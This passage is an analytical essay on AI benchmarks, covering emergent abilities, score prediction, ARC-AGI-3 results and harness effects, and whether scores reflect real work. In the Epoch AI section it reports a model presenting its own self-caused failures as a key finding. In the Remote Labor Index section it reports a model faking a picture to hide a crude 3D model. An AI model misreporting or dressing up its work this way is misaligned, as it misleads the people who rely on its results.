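Wei and colleagues had already considered the effect of scoring, and objected that a lack of partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because some of the jumps they reported were on multiple-choice tests, where there are no steps whose probabilities multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that multiple-choice marks are all-or-nothing too. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 49% to 51%, its mark goes from 0 to 1.

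Scoring explains a sudden jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. Test questions vary in difficulty, so larger models should pass questions that smaller ones fail, and the total should rise gradually with size. A jump in the total suggests that the questions are unusually alike or that the model learns what they all require at about the same time.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training loss instead of size to look for a point where scores begin to rise suddenly. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text during training, so lower is better. They trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's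 size, and then climbed.

The pattern remained on two of those four sets when Du and colleagues scored the models by the probability they gave to the right answer. The Brier score, the graded measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps, did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge if a model becomes less overconfident. The score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions, picking at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while giving each option 25% scores 0.75.

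This is good evidence that some abilities have a starting point, but weaker evidence for a threshold of general intelligence. Scores curved upwards at 2.2 instead of jumping, and the four test sets are less varied than they sound. Two are collections of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two are GSM8K and its Chinese translation.

The starting point of a jump may also have more to do with a test's format than its subject. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset part of a small language model at random and retrained it on a mixture of news and some MMLU exam questions, repeating this 80 times. Some of the retrained models scored near 0% on MMLU, and the rest scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so much of the gap came from learning to reply with a valid option, which is a real change in the model but not a jump in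 knowledge of law or history.

Zhao and colleagues also trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, some models could add longer numbers than those in their training, while others failed almost completely. A graded score showed the same split, but the share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size.

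Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, because training is expensive. If a small model fails by chance and the next larger one succeeds by chance, the graph shows a jump at a size that has no special importance. In the addition experiment, models did need a minimum size to succeed, but it was well below the size at which most of them succeeded.

The clearest evidence of a sudden change comes from inside the models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small models through training on tasks such as continuing a repeated string. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. At the same time, patterns suited to the task appeared in several attention heads, the parts of the model that select which earlier words to use.

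Baherwani and colleagues then put the attention patterns from the later copy into the earlier one, which recovered most of the missing performance. The scoring rule can't explain that result. But the timing of the jumps depended on the random seed, and larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, so the jumps don't happen at a fixed model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

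### When all-or-nothing scoring is right

Even if a jump comes entirely from the scoring, the scoring may be appropriate. All-or-nothing scoring suits a task like recalling a phone number, where one wrong digit makes the answer useless. Partial credit makes more sense for translation, because a text with nine correct sentences out of ten is still quite useful. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system should choose the scoring rule that fits the work, while someone studying how abilities develop should probably use several.

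A third way to describe the same improvement is by the length of task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a task of n steps half the time when pⁿ = 0.5. At 90% accuracy per step, n is about 7. At 99% it is about 69, and at 99.9% about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. Real systems can often fix their errors, and some steps are harder than others, so these numbers are only illustrative.

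Accuracy on each step can't exceed 100%, but a task can have any number of steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point about METR's time horizon, which can grow exponentially while the error rate shrinks towards zero. The same progress would therefore look like an approach to a limit if measured by step accuracy, the crossing of a threshold if measured by success on a ten-step task, and endless growth if measured by task length.

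### Predicting scores from smaller models

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies to critics that emergence is notable partly because smaller models' scores don't easily predict it. Whether a change is predictable is a separate question from whether it is sudden. Sunrise is sudden enough to time to the minute but easy to predict, while share prices can drift gradually and unpredictably.

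Researchers can predict loss very well. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a family of research models for which a forecast made with 1/300 of the computing power the largest model needed came within 0.2% of that model's loss. Scores on particular tests are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that a simple formula linked loss to performance on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores sometimes rose suddenly, but they could also fall, reverse direction, or show no clear trend. The 39% is a strict count because even a smooth S-shaped rise counts as not fitting the formula.

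One cause is that a multiple-choice mark depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 20%, while its probability for a tempting wrong answer rises from 5% to 30%. The model has improved on the right answer but now chooses the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect on a set of science questions. The probability of the right answer closely tracked computing power on about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the probability was compared with those of the listed wrong answers, and all-or-nothing marking weakened the link further. Using the Brier score, which is graded, didn't restore the link, so graded scoring doesn't guarantee predictable results.

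Prediction works better once models have begun to succeed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models in 130 experiments at Apple and fitted this formula on 12 benchmarks:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Krajewski and colleagues modelled benchmark accuracy with the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If each tenfold increase in computing power halves −log Q, accuracy rises from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and then 87%. One smooth formula therefore gives a score that starts near zero, climbs steeply and then flattens. It predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power than those used to fit it, to within about 2 percentage points on average. But they fitted it only to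 models at least 5 points above chance, so their result doesn't show that anyone can predict when a flat score will start to rise.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from models that score near zero. They gave the models hints, such as part of a worked solution, and measured how accuracy rose as the hints became more generous. They then fitted a formula to both model size and hint level and used it to predict a larger model's score without hints.

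One test used models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing power to forecast that model's score on GSM8K. The actual score was 25.9%. The forecast with hints was within 3 points, while an ordinary forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is strong evidence that models can make predictable progress while their scores stay near zero. It doesn't show that the progress was gradual from the start, because the formula allows for a flat stretch before the rise. The method also needs worked solutions, which may not exist for the hardest problems. Luck in training mattered here too. On GSM8K, the average error was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several models of most sizes, but 10.2 points when they used one model of each size.

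When scores are near zero, even the ranking of models can depend on the metric. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on a very hard exam. The ranking by average success barely agreed with the ranking by whether any of 50 attempts succeeded.

### What evidence could separate a threshold from a smooth approach

The shape of a score curve can't show whether the threshold view or the limit view is right, because a change of metric can turn a steep rise into a smooth one, or the reverse. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026, for example, doesn't by itself show that AI crossed a threshold. A smooth curve isn't evidence against a threshold either, because an average over many tasks can hide sudden changes in individual tasks.

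*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a jump still appears when the metric, the selection of questions or the wording of the prompt changes, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that the jump also needs to be checked across repeated training runs. A jump that passed all these checks would be good evidence of a threshold for one ability.

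A threshold for general intelligence would require abilities as different as law, coding and spatial reasoning to improve at the same point in training, in many separate runs. Researchers could then move the new mechanism into an earlier copy of the model, as Baherwani and colleagues did. If that one change improved all the abilities together, it would be strong evidence for the kind of line Ruthenis describes. The mechanisms Baherwani and colleagues found serve much narrower tasks, such as copying a string. If different abilities kept appearing at different times and through different mechanisms, that would favour the profile view.

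## What passing a test built for general intelligence shows

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Most benchmarks test a particular skill, such as mathematics or coding, but the ARC-AGI series is meant to test general intelligence. Its third version is therefore a good case for examining what passing such a test proves.

### Why skill alone isn't enough

François Chollet, who designed the series, explained the idea behind it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can build the skill in by hand, as the makers of Deep Blue did with chess, or supply so much training data that the system has already seen something close to every case it will meet. If two people play a card game equally well, but one has played ten games and the other ten thousand, the first is clearly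 the faster learner.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his formula amounts roughly to:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the information a system has about the task before it starts, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test cases go beyond that experience. A system does well if it handles very unfamiliar cases with few priors and little experience. Chollet averages the result over a chosen set of tasks, so anyone using the definition still has to name the tasks, as the relative view requires. He also defines these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, which makes them as hard to calculate as the complexities in Legg and Hutter's formula.

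The ARC-AGI tests are a workable substitute. They require only "core knowledge", such as simple counting, basic geometry and the idea of an object, which children typically have by age four. The designers also try to make every problem new to test-takers, so that nobody can prepare for it.

### Puzzles that models could practise for

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the held-out puzzles.

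Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that language models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, before OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on it, according to *Results* from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests.

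Some of this progress probably came from training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC uses the same colour code, but nobody had told the model the code or mentioned ARC. Chollet and colleagues take this as a strong sign that its training data contained many ARC puzzles. A company could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the results. The held-out puzzles would then be new to the model but similar to ones it had trained on. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether developers trained on such puzzles by accident or on purpose, or how much it raised scores.

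### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report, describes a test of the same name that replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but the model has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

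Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 others to test leading models and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition in which entrants submit their code. The held-out games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize doesn't count scores on the public games towards its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

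The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (human baseline / player's actions)²

A model that takes as many actions as the baseline gets 100%, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human median. The scoring caps the credit for beating the baseline. It also gives later levels more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that matched the baseline on the first three and then got stuck would score 40%.

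ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level was at first the second-best player's number of actions. Because one lucky run could set that baseline, ARC Prize switched to the median number of actions among players who completed the level.

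ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the human results as "Humans score 100%", which means only that at least some of the people who tried each game finished it. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* misread this as people reliably scoring above 90%. On the public games, which are the easier ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored about 48%.

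One critic, momom2, objects that the baseline is drawn only from people who succeeded. This is true, and it makes the standard harder for AI to meet, because the people who failed don't lower it. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical participant achieved. Participants had about 20 minutes per game and earned only $5 for finishing one, on top of a fixed fee, so some might have done better with more time or a bigger reward.

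### From 0.43% to 100%

GPT-5.5's score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Astra's two figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other figures are from ARC Prize's list of results.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
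| GPT-6 Astra, second harness | September | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% |

The list doesn't show which harness produced the October and November scores. Some other recent models still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can be good at the puzzles without being good at the games.

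### One model, two scores

Astra's two scores differ because the harnesses keep different information between actions. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes in its replies and discards its private reasoning after every action. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning and condenses the history of long games.

The second harness produced better results and cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole test instead of $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with this harness and 35.2% with the standard one. That setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from better handling of the game's history.

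OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% in the same table row as GPT-5.6's 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra used a different harness, but the table gave no score for GPT-5.6 with that harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between GPT-5.6's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

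It would help to know what GPT-5.6 would have scored with the second harness. On launch day, the Hacker News commenter intenex quoted an estimate "in the ballpark of ~30%" from the published scorecard. It is unclear who made the estimate. ARC Prize's own account of the Astra tests doesn't include it, though readers could easily assume it came from ARC Prize.

The figure is plausible. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 on the public games with similar settings in July, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. On the held-out games, the model would have scored about 22% if the settings had also nearly tripled its score, or about 33% if they had added the same 25 points.

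Suppose the right figure is 30%. The rise from 7.8% to 99.9% is about 92 points. If we change the harness first, it accounts for 22 of those points and the better model for the other 70. If we change the model first, it accounts for 55 points and the harness for 37. The results differ because the harness added more points to the stronger model's score than to the weaker model's. The harness therefore explains between about a quarter and two-fifths of the rise, and the better model explains the rest.

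TNW reports that a more elaborate harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but doesn't specify whether this was on the held-out games. If it was, a model from July could already do what Astra did, with the help of that harness.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. In its early tests, a harness that Duke University researchers had built using a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind such a result comes from the people who wrote the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI published its July experiment, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. The Provider Adapter relies on such settings.

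Gregory Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a real AGI wouldn't need a harness. But the people who set the human baseline could remember their thoughts between moves, and they would surely have done worse without that memory. The second harness therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the standard one makes it easier to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

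### Fewer actions than people

With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even in games it finished. Instead, leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

Astra was less efficient by other measures. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Thinking also doesn't count as an action, so a model can consider thousands of moves before making one.

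### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize described Astra as a step change but declined to call it AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. ARC Prize also said it had made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. TNW quotes Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

To some people, this looked like changing the standard after a system had met it. The commenter intenex argued that Astra was effectively AGI because it had passed the most famous test of progress towards AGI, even after the test's makers had repeatedly made it harder. Another commenter in the same discussion was sure there would be an ARC-AGI-4.

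The record mostly supports ARC Prize. Its March 25 launch announcement doesn't include the caveat, but Lukas Donkers, the first game developer it hired for the project, told Push to Talk while every leading model still scored below 1% that "if ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI." The technical report also describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. By that standard, making a new test after each success is what ARC Prize had already said it would do.

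The standard has drawbacks. Nobody can prove that such tasks are impossible to create, so researchers could at most report that a long search found none. The designers also look for tasks that current models fail, so a low first score on ARC-AGI-4 would partly reflect how they chose the tasks. It would show that a weakness exists, but not how common such weaknesses are.

When ARC Prize released its human data, it wrote that we do not yet have AGI and called the data "the receipt". This was reasonable at the time, because *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so one clear failure is enough to show that a model is not AGI. The leading models no longer clearly fail ARC-AGI-3, so ARC Prize has also lost this argument, and anyone who wants to show that these models are not AGI needs a different failure.

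### From success to method

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes a more basic objection to all such tests. Passing one doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence, even though a system with general intelligence would pass. To conclude that it does is to affirm the consequent, the same mistake as concluding from a wet pavement that it rained, when a street-cleaning truck may have gone by.

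Roitblat applies the point to the first ARC-AGI test, arguing that people could label every likely grid pattern with its rule and a model could then look up the answers. This would be feasible, Roitblat argues, because puzzles easy enough for people use only a tiny share of the possible grids. Nobody could label all 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to fill a 30-by-30 grid with ten colours. Training on millions of similar puzzles would be a looser version of the same method, and Chollet and colleagues think something like it happened.

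Donkers's forecast also supports Roitblat. Donkers, who had helped to build ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate it. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which build on existing methods. Donkers therefore apparently misjudged which methods could pass the test.

But Roitblat goes too far in concluding that benchmarks can't help us work out how a system succeeded. A wet street could be the result of rain or a water truck, but if the roofs are wet too, rain is a much better explanation. Benchmark results can also make one explanation of a system's success more likely than another, and ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence of this kind.

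The held-out games make it unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions, but they don't rule it out. Leading models play these games through their companies' servers, so the games could leak, and earlier OpenAI models had already played them. The 55 competition games would be a better check, but testing Astra on them would expose them in the same way.

Action counts are strong evidence against blind trial and error. Apart from some easy first levels, the designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The program that won a 2025 trial competition learned which actions changed the screen, explored as many as it could, and scored 12.58%. Astra needed about half as many actions as a typical successful person, so it must have had a good reason for most of them. It may have searched through many moves in its private reasoning, but it would have needed a fairly accurate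 idea of the rules to predict what those moves would do.

Replays can reveal a success that came from a wrong idea. ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the models' reasoning. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be finished despite the mistake, but the second required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. This is a small example of Roitblat's point, and it shows why finishing a whole game is much better evidence than finishing one level.

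In its visible notes, Astra used the notation it had invented for positions, rules and planned moves, as one would expect from a player who had worked out the game. However, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the second harness preserves, so outsiders know least about the highest-scoring run. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public games, so outsiders also can't check which held-out games were hard for a model.

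All this makes it likely that Astra works out the rules of unfamiliar games, but it is unclear whether it can learn almost anything quickly or only small games with fixed rules. A company could produce the narrower ability by training a model on thousands of invented games. Kamradt said that ARC Prize asks companies whether they have trained on its tasks, but it has to rely on their answers. Google and Anthropic passed 97% within about ten weeks of Astra's result, which could be due to general progress, the change of harness or this kind of training.

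Chollet's 2019 definition would count practice on similar games as experience, and the more of it a model had, the less intelligence a given score would show. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes after a game begins, so a company could still get a high score by training its model on data from similar games. Better evidence would come from giving a finished model a very different kind of task that its developers could not have foreseen, and measuring how much experience the model needs to learn it.

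## Whether scores carry over to work that the tests leave out

Suppose someone claims that a system can do a range of office work, and tests cover 80% of that work. The system succeeds on 97% of the tested work. If it would fail at everything else, its overall success rate is 0.80 × 0.97, or 77.6%. If it would succeed at everything else, the rate is 97.6%. The 20-point difference comes from the untested work, so adding questions on work that the tests already cover can't reduce it. Anyone claiming 90% overall would need a reason to think that the system succeeds on at least 62% of the untested work.

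Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the failure rate. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for tasks drawn the same way. If all 300 came from the tested 80% of the work, the overall failure rate could still be nearly 21%, because the system might fail every task in the other 20%.

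The tasks also have to be independent. If the 300 tasks were ten versions each of 30 problems, and a system that solved one version of a problem always solved the other nine, they would provide only as much evidence as 30 tasks. The upper limit on the failure rate would be almost 10%.

Bean and colleagues found that few benchmarks draw their tasks at random, so a claim that scores carry over to untested tasks usually needs other support, such as evidence that the tested and untested tasks depend on the same ability, or a trial on the work itself.

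### Benchmarks that claim to be general

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is an early statement of this problem. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything. Its rooms contain odd assortments of things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that influential benchmarks such as ImageNet, for recognising pictures, and GLUE, for understanding language, are like the museum. Particular people put them together for limited purposes, and other researchers then treated progress on them as progress towards general ability. More than 100 of the 1,000 categories in the best-known version of ImageNet are dog breeds.

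Raji and colleagues are right that no finite benchmark contains everything, but a sample can be informative without doing so. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters can be a good guide to the views of millions. The bigger problem is that benchmark designers don't choose tasks at random, so we can't work out from the scores how well a system would do on the tasks they left out.

The 2025 review by Bean and colleagues suggests that practice had not improved much. Besides noting the missing evidence of construct validity, they found that only about 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, a reader cannot easily tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

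Epoch AI began publishing its own reviews of benchmarks in October 2026. Stewart (2026) described them in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported on eight more benchmarks in the same publication. Epoch AI graded one as Verified and three as Flawed, and the other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, especially if the reviewers didn't choose them at random, but it is discouraging that half couldn't be judged.

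A sound benchmark may also fail to predict results elsewhere. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their scores on three more practical tests, which covered science questions, extracting names and other details from text, and programming. Models that did better on the puzzles didn't reliably do better on the practical tests. Epoch AI found more encouraging correlations between benchmarks in different subjects, but it too compared benchmarks only with one another.

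### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores might overstate how useful a model is at work. Test designers often set difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

Epoch AI therefore tried models on work its own staff do regularly. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

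Epoch AI graded the results by hand, using the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

They warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its report then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who graded only the writing could have given the report a good mark.

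Epoch AI published another round in November, covering six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong found that none of them met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they may be unreliable at checking their own output.

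GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is good evidence that models with similar scores on a general index can differ widely in how well they do the work of a particular workplace. GPT-6 Astra also scored 65% in October. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, GPT-6.2 Astra's gain on the index came with no improvement at Epoch AI's work.

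OpenAI's launch page for the model, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". The heading doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's finding, because other employers may accept work that Epoch AI would send back. But a customer would need to know which industry and whose standards OpenAI meant.

Epoch AI's sample is small and wasn't random. Even if it had drawn the 11 October tasks at random from all its work, a model that failed all 11 could still, at 95% confidence, be able to do up to 24% of that work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers drop the tasks that AI has mastered, models will fail most of the tasks that remain.

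The 17-point gap is uncertain for the same reason. If the difference between two models typically varies by about 30 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks would be off by about 9 points by chance. The true gap could therefore be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

All the tasks also come from one research organisation with its own taste. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, while Epoch AI's designer made a clean, simple one. Another employer might have minded the clutter less. The results are therefore weak evidence about accountancy or nursing, but they do show that a record score on a general index doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

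Epoch AI found a similar gap in AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models hadn't seen. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. AI can already do much of the software engineering in such research, so tests of individual tasks seem to be a poor guide to how well models can carry out a whole project. However, these early results compare the models with only one human innovation.

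### Small changes to a task

A score might not carry over even to a slightly different version of the same question. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a question only if a model was right on every repeated try and every close variant.

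If the variants were as easy as the originals, the models made mistakes on about 3% of tries, spread over about 14% of the questions. They still got those questions right roughly four times in five, so a single try would usually have missed the problem. Someone using a model repeatedly would eventually notice. If a model had a 3% chance of getting each employee's payslip wrong each month, independently of other months, about 14% of employees would have had at least one wrong payslip after five months.

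Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do but hide its failures on easy ones. Their own questions started from known failures, so they aren't a fair sample of easy tasks, and the 14% figure is probably higher than the share of ordinary easy questions on which these models are unreliable. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the mistakes, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This pattern makes it easier to predict where else a model will be unreliable.

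Epoch AI tried a bigger change with the video game Slay the Spire. The game is nearly ten years old, and models may have learned a lot about it from their training text, so Epoch AI also tested them on its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that at the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, with top human players winning an estimated 95% of runs compared with 85% in the original, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Astra is better at the sequel. But if Astra had relied only on remembered advice about the original, it should have done very badly at the sequel. Some skill evidently carried over, although a sequel is a much smaller change than a new kind of work.

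### Broader samples of paid work

Tests that cover many occupations avoid relying on one employer. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks. One task is to write a report for a police chief on buying new rifles. GDPval includes only jobs that people do mostly on a computer.

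The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the 240 projects, from 23 fields, took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000. In one project, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

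The same model scored very differently on the two tests. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, it succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Both tests compare AI with professionals, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the model gets the files it needs. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people more than 25 hours on average, and many require specialised software for design, video or sound.

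Results on the Remote Labor Index have since improved quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best result rose from about 6 successful projects to about 38 in less than a year. Some of the gain may be due to a better harness and bigger budgets, since the newer models had up to 24 hours per project and Fable 5 could spend $150 on each.

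The index also shows why such tests are expensive to run. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of earlier models. The judge still ranked newer models well, but it overstated their success rates, putting GPT-5.5 at 17.9% instead of 6.3% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% instead of 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and AI systems are still bad at using 3D software.

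METR's time horizon didn't carry over to the freelance projects either, because models' success rates didn't fall as the projects got longer. For example, current models can't transcribe some music that a professional could transcribe quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The developers of two newer tests select tasks differently again. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say in *GDPx* that they left out industries such as government, real estate and insurance because they expect advanced AI to earn most of its early revenue elsewhere. Agents' Last Exam covers 55 sub-industries, and its public version has 122 tasks.

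| Test | Work it samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
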